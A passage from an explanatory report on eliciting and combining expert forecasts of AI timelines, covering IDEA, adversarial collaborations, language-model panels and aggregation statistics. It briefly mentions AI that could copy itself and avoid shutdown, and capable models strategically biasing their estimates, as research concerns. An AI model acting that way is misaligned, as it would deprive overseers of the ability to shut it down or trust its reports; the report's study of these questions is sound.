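For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for medical researchers, lists the four questions in this order and suggests practicing on something simple, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which people were less overconfident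 when they chose their own level of confidence than when the researchers set one.

IDEA is best suited to measuring agreement. A Sheffield group always ends with a single distribution. If half of its members expect a milestone around 2035 and half around 2075, an impartial observer would probably spread the probability over both periods, and a reader could not tell the result from that of a group whose members were all equally unsure. Delphi has a similar drawback if the rounds continue until the answers converge. Hemming and colleagues warn against treating consensus as the goal, and criticize the IPCC for asking groups to reach it with little advice on how to do so.

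### One question about HLMI in two rounds

Suppose four invented experts answer an IDEA question about the year in which HLMI will first be feasible. Their first answers are:

| | Lowest | Highest | Best | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 2028 | 2048 | 2036 | 80% | 2028–2048 |
| Elena | 2032 | 2062 | 2041 | 60% | 2029–2069 |
| Farid | 2052 | 2112 | 2077 | 100% | 2057–2105 |
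| Ines | 2033 | 2053 | 2038 | 50% | 2030–2062 |
| Average | | | 2048 | | 2036–2071 |

The analyst calculates the last column so that the experts can compare their ranges. If an expert's confidence is *c* percent, the analyst multiplies the distance from her best estimate to each end of her range by 80/*c*. Ines is only 50% confident, so her distances of 5 and 15 years become 8 and 24. If she thinks the wider range is wrong, she can change her answers in the second round.

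The facilitator asks the people with the earliest and latest dates to explain them. Farid says that employers will take decades to replace their workers. The facilitator points out that the question is about what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Elena describes repair work that robots still fail at, which Dev had not considered because he was thinking about office jobs. Elena and Ines keep their estimates, and the others revise theirs:

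| | Best, first round | Best, second round | Range at 80%, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 2036 | 2040 | 2030–2060 |
| Elena | 2041 | 2041 | 2029–2069 |
| Farid | 2077 | 2049 | 2035–2081 |
| Ines | 2038 | 2038 | 2030–2062 |
| Average | 2048 | 2042 | 2031–2068 |

The best estimates were 41 years apart before the discussion and 11 years apart after it. Most of the original disagreement was about the question rather than AI. Farid's correction moved the average seven years earlier, and Dev's new information moved it one year later.

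IDEA's four questions do not yield a full probability distribution for timelines, because they do not specify whether the best estimate is a median or the most likely year, or how the 20% probability outside an 80% interval divides between earlier and later dates. They also do not account for the possibility that HLMI never arrives. An expert who gives that a 30% chance cannot have 80% confidence in any range of years. The analyst could instead ask for the probability of HLMI by 2040, along with the lowest and highest probabilities the expert finds plausible.

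### Evidence that discussion improves accuracy

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about the reef in 2016. They invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round, and assigned these at random to eight groups. The groups discussed their answers by email for ten days, and 58 people took part in the second round. The researchers could later check 13 of the answers. They scored the best estimates on a logarithmic scale on which 0 is perfect and the worst possible score on any question is 0.31:

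| Median error | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Group averages | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Discussion reduced the typical individual's error by about a sixth. Averaging a group's first answers, without discussion, reduced it by about a quarter, and doing both produced the lowest error. The groups' 80% ranges were also better calibrated after discussion, containing the true value 77% of the time, up from 69%.

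People typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates. Of the 44 who changed any, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. When a group's average changed, it improved only about half the time. Six of the eight groups still became more accurate overall, presumably because some of the improvements were large. The largest improvements often came from clearing up a misunderstanding. Two of the questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording.

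The main weakness of the study is that every group had a discussion, so people might have improved just as much if the researchers had only asked them to think again. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe earlier research on discussion as mixed. Some studies found that discussion made people overconfident, or brought their answers closer together without making them more accurate. Others found improvements when the discussion aimed to clarify the question and test the evidence rather than to reach agreement.

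The reef questions also resolved within about seven months, and many were about quantities that scientists had measured for years. Discussion should clear up misreadings of a question about HLMI just as well, but it is much less certain that discussion improves a forecast for 2050 among people who have all understood the question.

### Evidence and social pressure

Dev moved his date from 2036 to 2040 because he learned something about robots. The second table would look the same if he had moved it because Elena was a famous professor, or because he felt uncomfortable giving the earliest date. Anonymous answers and private revisions reduce the pressure to conform, but someone who sees only the group's average may still move toward it. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing groups whose members see only each other's numbers, groups whose members also see the reasons, and groups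 whose members revise without seeing either.

Even if experts converge entirely because of good evidence, their forecasts are no longer independent. If Elena is wrong about the robots, Dev's forecast now contains the same error. Statisticians can express this loss of independence as an effective number of experts. If *n* equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is only as precise as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. Ten experts are therefore equivalent to about five independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to fewer than two if it is 0.5. Discussion can still be worthwhile, since it may reduce every expert's error, but ten similar dates after a discussion are not ten separate confirmations.

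A small workshop on AI and cyberattacks shows that the result can depend strongly on which experts talk to each other. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 experts to a two-hour online IDEA session. Seven completed it, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from a cybersecurity test for AI models. For each task, they estimated how likely criminals would be to succeed at one step of an attack if that task were the hardest their AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

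The experts discussed the tasks in two separate groups that had the same materials. One group came to think that success at the harder tasks would give criminals a major advantage, while the other came to think it was a poor guide to real attacks, which are messier. On the fourth task, the first group's estimates were 20 percentage points apart before the discussion and five points apart after it, but the difference between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Anyone who watched only one group would have seen the experts coming to agree and missed the growing difference between the groups. These figures come from only five people, so much of the pattern may be due to chance.

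Researchers who want to measure agreement on AI timelines should publish the first private estimates as well as the revised ones, and run several groups that have no contact with each other. Eight groups separately arriving at dates near 2045 would be much stronger evidence than 80 people arriving at them in a single discussion. Small groups also seem to lose little accuracy. In the reef study, the average of all 58 people's estimates was no more accurate than the typical group of five to nine.

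### The persuasion tournament and the adversarial collaboration

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, forecast dangers to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked alone at first, then in teams of their own kind and later in mixed teams. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. (The two groups were about equally accurate on questions that resolved by mid-2025.)

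The AI experts thought human extinction from AI this century was much more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that participants, who also had many other questions to discuss, did not have enough time to absorb the arguments about AI.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 gave people much more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe this "adversarial collaboration", a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked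 to each other online and by video. The medians were:

| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

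The gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Even this overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public turning their attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had led to the extinction of others. The groups also looked for questions whose answers would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself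 and avoid shutdown, but the groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

The last two rows of the table matter most for timelines. The groups gave almost the same probability that AI will surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, but their dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart. The groups may have different timelines even for the cognitive work they agreed on, because the question covered only one date.

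Participants also expected to change their own minds if their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may either defer to their peers or infer that colleagues whose reasoning they trust have learned something new. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, but did not test it. Either way, a later shift in opinion among such people would provide less independent evidence than the number who changed their minds suggests.

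A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the project, took the skeptics' refusal to revise their estimates as evidence against the concerned group. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. This is reasonable, but superforecasters earned their records on much shorter-range questions, so their judgment is weaker evidence about 2100.

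The project is also weak evidence of how far most AI researchers would revise their forecasts, because its organizers chose people who disagreed strongly. Few ESPAI respondents have thought much about when HLMI will arrive, so discussion might change their forecasts more. Small changes are common when committed opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

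### Panels of language models

Structured elicitation takes a lot of experts' time. For a second IDEA study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts and recruited nine, a convenience sample of people they could reach who were willing to help. The experts again saw benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They answered IDEA's four questions in their own time, before and after an online workshop led by superforecasters. A single attack scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert, and the process took weeks or months.

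The researchers therefore also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the questions as five different cybersecurity specialists. Its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones. For some quantities, they predicted that a more capable AI model would help attackers less, even though they had been told that it could also do all the easier tasks.

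Lorenz and Fritz propose running the whole Delphi process with language models, which play both the experts and the mediator. Nobody can observe the true value of most quantities that such panels would estimate, so the researchers test the panels indirectly. First, they hide a known result, such as an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, and ask the panel to estimate it from the other scores. Their two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. Second, they check that the estimates respond to evidence. When they removed the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the panels lost most or all of their ability to predict the scores.

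These tests show that the panels can use relevant information, but forecasting HLMI is much harder. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel could see, which is always the situation when forecasting HLMI. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a well-known study in which scientists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, both models gave about half the human median. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Newer models may do better on such comparisons, but nobody knows whether the human estimates for 2300 are right either.

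A simulated panel is particularly poor evidence of agreement. In one test, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before mediation and 0.5 points after. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points, and mediation hardly changed this. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and the differences between models, rather than by the panel's final agreement.

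*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that using AI to assess AI is circular. A model's estimates reflect its training data, and more capable models might bias their answers strategically. Policymakers may also trust human experts more, even where models forecast equally well. Because human experts are so scarce, Jackson and colleagues do not want to exclude simulated ones, but they call for much better validation and for human oversight.

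The circularity is worse for timelines than for most other subjects. A language model was probably trained on text about the ESPAI results, so if a simulated panel put HLMI at 2047, it might only be repeating them. The panel's answer also wouldn't show what AI researchers currently believe, which is what a survey of agreement is meant to measure.

Simulated experts could be more useful for testing questions before people answer them. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's studies, most of the simulated experts based their estimates of ransom payments on the wrong figure. Their written reasoning showed that the instructions were ambiguous, and clearer wording largely fixed the problem. AI Impacts could test draft questions about HLMI and FAOL the same way, by having models answer them and checking the models' reasoning for signs of confusion. It would still need to interview researchers, since people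 may misread questions that models understand.

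## Combining individual forecasts and measuring disagreement

Grace and colleagues calculated the best-known date from the 2023 ESPAI, 2047 for a 50% chance of HLMI, by fitting a curve to each of 1,714 respondents' answers and averaging the curves. Both steps involve choices that can change the date, and the averaged curve does not show how much the respondents disagreed.

### From three answers to a curve

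Among respondents who were asked fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Suppose one respondent gave exactly these answers. To average her forecast with those of people who answered for different years or probabilities, the analyst needs her probability for every year, so has to draw a curve through or near her three points.

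Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times with two adjustable numbers, scale and shape. The scale stretches the whole curve, so doubling it doubles the time to every date. The shape sets the proportions between the dates. This respondent's 50% date is four times as far away as her 10% date, and only a shape of about 1.5 produces that ratio. With that shape, the 90% date is about 2.6 times as far away as the 50% date, or 53 years in her case. She answered 50 years, so the curve fits her answers well.

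If she had answered 150 years for 90%, no gamma curve could pass through all three points, just as a straight line usually can't pass through three points chosen at random. The analyst then has to decide which errors matter most. Grace and colleagues choose the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's. Here, the best curve passes almost exactly through the first two points, but it gives HLMI a chance of more than 99.9% within 150 years, compared with her 90%.

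Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives it 99.98%. The fit cuts the chance that it takes longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

This happens because ignoring a 90% answer adds little error. A curve that is too high at that point can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points, since no probability exceeds 100%, whereas it can miss a 50% answer by up to 50 points. Likewise, a curve that is too low at a 10% answer can be wrong by at most 10 points. Accordingly, Adamczewski finds that when the gamma curve fits badly, the worst error is always at the 10% or 90% point.

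He recommends measuring error with log loss instead. If the respondent's probability is *p* and the curve's is *q*, the log loss is −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]. Moving the curve from 50% to 60% where the respondent said 50% adds 0.02 to this loss. Moving it from 90% to 99.98% where she said 90% adds 0.53, about 26 times as much. Squared error rises by about 0.01 in both cases.

Adamczewski also replaces the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can repeat the analysis. His method is clearly better for individual respondents, since squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data he examined. But neither change makes much difference to the group's curve. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though he writes that he does not fully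 understand why the effect is so small.

Grace and colleagues recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years. If a respondent gave 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, the third answer would not affect the gamma fit, which would put her 90% date 53 years away. Answers of "never" were rare. The average answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million years, so at most 1% of the people who answered that question can have written "never".

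Grace and colleagues average all the respondents' curves with equal weight. The respondent with the typical answers gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043. If she changed this to 100%, the group's probability for 2043 would rise by 0.03 percentage points.

### Three ways to combine probabilities

An analyst can combine probabilities for the same year in several ways:

- The mean of probabilities is their sum divided by the number of experts. Grace and colleagues use this method.
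- The median is the middle probability when the analyst lists them in order. Adamczewski uses this one.
- For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* experts together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. The mean is 5.5%, and so is the median, since there are only two forecasts. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their product is 1 to 891, and the square root of that, the geometric mean of the odds, is about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2%.

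If the first expert lowers her estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, although she now considers the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity to extreme estimates is the method's main attraction, but it helps only if the expert has good reason to be so sure. If she is overconfident, her mistake strongly affects the result.

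The method also fails when someone answers 0% or 100%, as many ESPAI respondents did. A single 0% makes the combined probability zero whatever the other experts say, unless one of them says 100%, in which case the result is undefined. An analyst can replace these answers with less extreme ones, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1%, but the result then depends on the limit. For two experts who say 0% and 50%, a limit of 1% gives a combined probability of 9.1%, and a limit of 0.1% gives 3.1%.

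Adamczewski tried several limits and found that the mean of the ESPAI probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. He considers this an extreme restriction because the survey asks half of the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates. But most of them had not thought much about when HLMI would arrive, so it may make sense to give their most extreme answers little weight.

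An analyst could also combine the years that experts give for each probability, instead of the probabilities they give for each year. The mean is useless for this because a few enormous numbers dominate it. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The median gives the same curve with either method. An expert gives at least a 50% chance by 2050 exactly when her 50% date is 2050 or earlier, so the middle expert is the same whether the analyst ranks probabilities or dates.

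The three invented experts from the start of this report, A, B and C, show how the methods differ:

| | by 2030 | by 2040 | by 2050 | by 2060 | by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 13% | 37% | 53% | 68% | 87% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 60% | 65% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11% | 32% | 53% | 72% | 89% |

The median reaches 50% in 2040 and the other two in about 2048. The median is also lower than the mean in 2030 and higher in 2080. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. In each case, the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it makes the timing look more certain.

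None of these methods is sure to produce a calibrated forecast, even from calibrated experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns of this problem with averages, and the earlier example of 20 tests shows how it arises. Ana, who gave every test 50%, and Ben, who gave 90% to ten tests and 10% to the other ten, were both perfectly calibrated. Their average is 70% for the first ten tests and 30% for the rest, but AI passed 90% of the first ten and 10% of the rest. The average was too cautious because it gave Ana's forecasts, which didn't distinguish between the tests, as much weight as Ben's.

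### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changes

Adamczewski's main curve differs from the published ones in three ways. He uses flexible curves, combines them by the median, and merges the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (FAOL), giving the two questions equal weight:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Old method, occupations (FAOL) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
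| New method, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for a 50% chance of FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The new 80% date is earlier than both of the old ones, even though it comes from the same answers, because it uses the median instead of the mean. If a fifth of respondents give a milestone no chance by some year, the mean for that year cannot exceed 80%, however certain everyone else is. This is why the old FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843. The median does not depend on how low the lowest answers are, so the time between the 20% and 80% dates falls to 55 years, from 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL, although no respondent has become more certain.

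Merging the two questions and taking the median both affect the earlier dates. Under the old method, HLMI has about a 50% chance by 2048 and FAOL about 18%, so an equally weighted mean of the two would be about one-third. Taking the median instead lowers this to 20%. The 50% date changes less. Linear interpolation between the old dates suggests that the mean of both questions would reach 50% around 2080, close to Adamczewski's 2073. The choice between mean and median therefore matters most to someone who needs to know about unusually early or late arrival.

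Adamczewski rates his own confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and chose it mainly for convenience. The mean has a clearer interpretation. It is the probability for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right and has no way to tell them apart. For planning, that is a reason to prefer it, because it retains the views of the minority who expect automation very early or never. The median is better for describing a typical respondent. (Both count everyone equally, whereas some other methods give more weight to experts with better records.)

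He is more confident about merging the two questions. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest gave neither. Publishing two dates had therefore not stopped writers from choosing the earlier one. But a merged date hides how differently people answered the two questions, so it would be safer to publish the merged curve alongside both originals.

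Adamczewski advises against reducing the survey to a single year. For a short summary, he suggests reporting that the surveyed experts think automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. This conveys that the forecast is uncertain, but readers could still assume that the experts agree on it. His longer version prevents that assumption by adding the range of individual answers.

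### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

Averaging forecasts can hide disagreement. If all ten experts on one panel give HLMI a 50% chance by 2050, and on another panel five experts say 0% and five say 100%, the mean is 50% for both panels. A pooled curve would show the same point for 2050 whether the experts all agreed that the matter was uncertain or were certain of opposite answers.

A short calculation separates the two. Let *p* be each expert's probability and *m* the mean of these probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, *p*(1 − *p*) measures how uncertain an expert is. It is zero when she says 0% or 100%, and reaches its highest value, 0.25, when she says 50%. Its average over the panel is:

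average of *p*(1 − *p*) = *m* − average of *p*²

The variance of *p*, the usual measure of how far the experts are from each other, is:

variance of *p* = average of *p*² − *m*²

When the analyst adds the two lines, the average of *p*² cancels out, leaving *m* − *m*², which is *m*(1 − *m*). Therefore:

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The left side is the uncertainty in the pooled forecast. The first term on the right is the experts' own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement:

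| | Pooled uncertainty | Experts' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts at 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Five at 0%, five at 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Experts A, B and C, by 2040 | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.036 |

Disagreement accounts for none of the first panel's pooled uncertainty, all of the second's and 15% of the uncertainty among A, B and C.

The 2023 ESPAI results partly resemble the second panel. When Adamczewski plotted how many respondents gave each probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average for each year lies between the clusters, where there are few answers. Answers about HLMI varied widely but did not split into two clusters in any year.

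The published percentiles allow a rough version of the calculation for HLMI. People who got the fixed-years question gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years, so the pooled uncertainty is 0.347 × 0.653, or 0.227. The percentiles are compatible with a variance in respondents' answers of about 0.04 to 0.14, so disagreement makes up between 17% and 63% of the total. The anonymized answers that AI Impacts has published would give an exact figure.

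LEAP's researchers did this calculation for their own panel. Many of their questions ask for a quantity, such as the percentage of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, so each expert gives a range instead of a single probability. The total variance is again the average variance of the experts' individual forecasts plus the variance of the experts' means. Across all the questions in the first three surveys that asked for a range, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. Among members of the public, disagreement accounted for 63%.

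Experts do not always disagree more, relative to their own uncertainty, when they look further ahead. For work hours, the disagreement share rose from 35% for forecasts about 2025 to 47% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, the disagreement share fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040.

These shares do not measure the size of the disagreement. A panel whose forecasts are all within two points of each other could have a 51% disagreement share if each expert is very sure. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast for work hours, which combines both kinds of variation, rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030. The split also depends on the curve that the researchers fit to each expert's three answers, especially on the curve's extremes, which the experts were not asked about. LEAP's researchers therefore also publish simpler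 measures that don't require a curve.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the spread of experts' probabilities for a fixed year. An analyst reports the range of the middle half, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. For full automation by 2048, Adamczewski's merged data give a middle half of 1% to 60%, meaning that a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 1% or less and another quarter gave 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

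Part of this spread comes from the questions, because the merged data combine two milestones and two answer formats. Adamczewski acknowledges that some people would therefore call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. Answers to a single question in a single format avoid the problem. The following table shows the middle 70% of such answers, without any fitted curves:

| | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
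|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 70 | 20 to 200 |

Respondents still disagree widely when they all answer the same question, so the wording explains only part of the spread.

The last two rows use a second measure, the spread of experts' median dates. Counting from 2023, the middle 70% of respondents put their median for HLMI between 2030 and 2073, and for FAOL between 2043 and 2223. This measure is easy to understand and doesn't require the analyst to choose a year. But it uses only each forecast's median, so it doesn't distinguish A from B, who have the same median.

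The third measure is the share of experts who give an event at least a stated probability, which is what people usually mean by "most experts expect". Fewer than half of the respondents who got the fixed-years question gave HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years, but at least half of those who got the fixed-probabilities question put their 50% date within 20 years. The claim that most AI researchers expected HLMI by 2043 is therefore false for the first group and borderline for the second. A weakness of this measure is that a 50% threshold separates forecasts of 49% and 51% but groups 51% with 100%.

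LEAP's results show how the measures work together. In 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics:

| | Lowest quarter of experts | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
| By 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

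More than half of the experts thought success by 2040 was more likely than not, so a newspaper could have reported that most experts expected it. The quartiles show that this majority existed alongside a gap of 51 points between the more skeptical quarter and the more confident one. (In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes.)

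The same paper reports that 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult math problems, by the end of 2030. The median forecast was 75%, and a quarter of experts expected 60% or less. (By Todd's count, models reached 94% by September 2026.) The share expecting at least 90% would be misleading on its own, because the other 77% includes both people who expected 89% and people who expected 40%.

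Readers can easily mistake a typical expert's uncertainty for disagreement among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional dates for AGI, from 2039 for a 25% chance to 2065 for 75%, are the medians of the experts' answers at each probability. These medians would be the same if every expert had given these dates, or if one expert had given them and the rest had split evenly between much earlier and much later dates. To measure agreement, an analyst would need the quartiles of the experts' individual 50% dates.

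Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. In the 2023 ESPAI, 671 people estimated how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. 10% answered "a lot", 46% "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Yet among people who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, about 30% chose 2030 or earlier, or 2073 or later. Either many respondents consider a difference of two or three decades moderate, or they overestimate how closely their colleagues agree with them.

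### Why a narrow confidence interval is not agreement

Grace and colleagues calculate the 95% confidence interval around the published ESPAI curves by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the average each time. The interval shows how much the average varies between these samples.

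The width of the interval depends on both the spread of the answers and the number of respondents. For an average probability, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 times the standard deviation of the answers, divided by the square root of the number of people. Suppose that opinion is as divided as it could be, with half of the respondents at 0% and half at 100%. The standard deviation is then 50 percentage points, and the margin depends only on the size of the sample:

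| Respondents | Margin of error around an average of 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points |
| 461 (HLMI question, 2022) | 4.6 points |
| 1,714 (HLMI question, 2023) | 2.4 points |

So even total disagreement would have produced a narrow interval in 2023. The interval helps readers judge whether the average really changed between two surveys, but it contains almost no information about agreement.

Adamczewski shows the range of opinion with a shaded band containing the middle half of the curves. This is more systematic than plotting a random selection of curves, as Grace and colleagues do. He chose the middle half because a band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole graph.

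### How the OECD measured consensus

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) faced a similar problem in its AI and the Future of Skills project. The project asked computer scientists whether current AI could answer the questions in the OECD's tests of adults and school students, and later whether it could do certain tasks from people's jobs. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the project measured consensus. Because the experts were mainly rating existing technology rather than forecasting, the answers should have been knowable, and the project considered agreement highly desirable.

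The project counted how often more than half of the experts, or more than two-thirds, gave the same rating. It also calculated the range of the middle half of the ratings, the standard deviation, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient of variation is a poor choice for probabilities because it is the same for two experts who say 1% and 3% as for two who say 20% and 60%, although the first pair is 2 percentage points apart and the second is 40.

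Another measure, kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two experts each answer "yes" to 90% of the questions regardless of content, they will agree on 82% of them, and kappa will be zero. In the OECD's studies, kappa generally indicated low agreement.

The project gave the experts more detailed instructions and changed the rating scales, but their ratings still varied considerably. Between the 2016 pilot and the later studies, agreement increased on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy questions. When the experts met to discuss their ratings, however, they mostly agreed about what AI could do. Some had rated whether a system could answer the specific test questions, while others had imagined a system with the broader ability the questions were meant to represent. They also knew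 about different research. A specialist in language, for example, may not have followed the latest results in computer vision.

The project invited the experts to change their ratings after the meetings, but none did, so the ratings still showed disagreement that the discussion had largely resolved. Some of the spread in ESPAI answers could also be disagreement that discussion would resolve, since the respondents never meet, but an analyst cannot tell how much from the answers alone.

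Baret and colleagues concluded that expert ratings were too expensive to collect regularly and did not agree well enough to serve as the main measure of AI's abilities. The OECD therefore turned to direct evidence such as benchmark results, which the experts had been citing anyway, and now relies on experts more to interpret that evidence than to rate AI themselves. Nobody can test the AI systems of 2050, so timeline researchers have to keep asking for opinions. But they can ask for written reasons along with the numbers, as LEAP does, and check whether people who give different dates disagree about AI or understood the question differently.

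## Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions

An equally weighted average gives an expert whose ranges rarely contain the true value as much influence as one whose ranges usually do. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These are questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the experts do not know. The model is named after classical statistics because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data.

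*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) counts 45 professionally commissioned studies that had used the classical model by 2006, and analyzes 33 later ones for clients such as the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security.

### Seed questions

An expert should be able to give a fairly narrow range that contains the answer to a seed question, but isn't expected to know the exact answer. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, used the model to estimate how often people catch various diseases from food rather than from water, animals or each other. They recruited 72 experts for 19 overlapping panels and asked each panel 10 to 12 seed questions by telephone, without letting anyone look up the answers. One question was how many confirmed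 cases of campylobacteriosis (a bacterial infection) per 100,000 people the European Union's food safety agency would list for 2012 in a forthcoming report. Another was how much improvements in water, sanitation and hygiene had reduced diarrheal illness, according to a 2005 review.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) ranks seed questions by how closely they resemble the questions of interest. The best are predictions on the same subject that resolve shortly after the interviews. Past facts on the same subject and predictions on a neighboring subject are acceptable, and past facts on a neighboring subject are a last resort. Analysts rarely find enough predictions that resolve in time, so they mostly rely on past data that the experts are unlikely to have memorized.

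### How the analyst scores an expert

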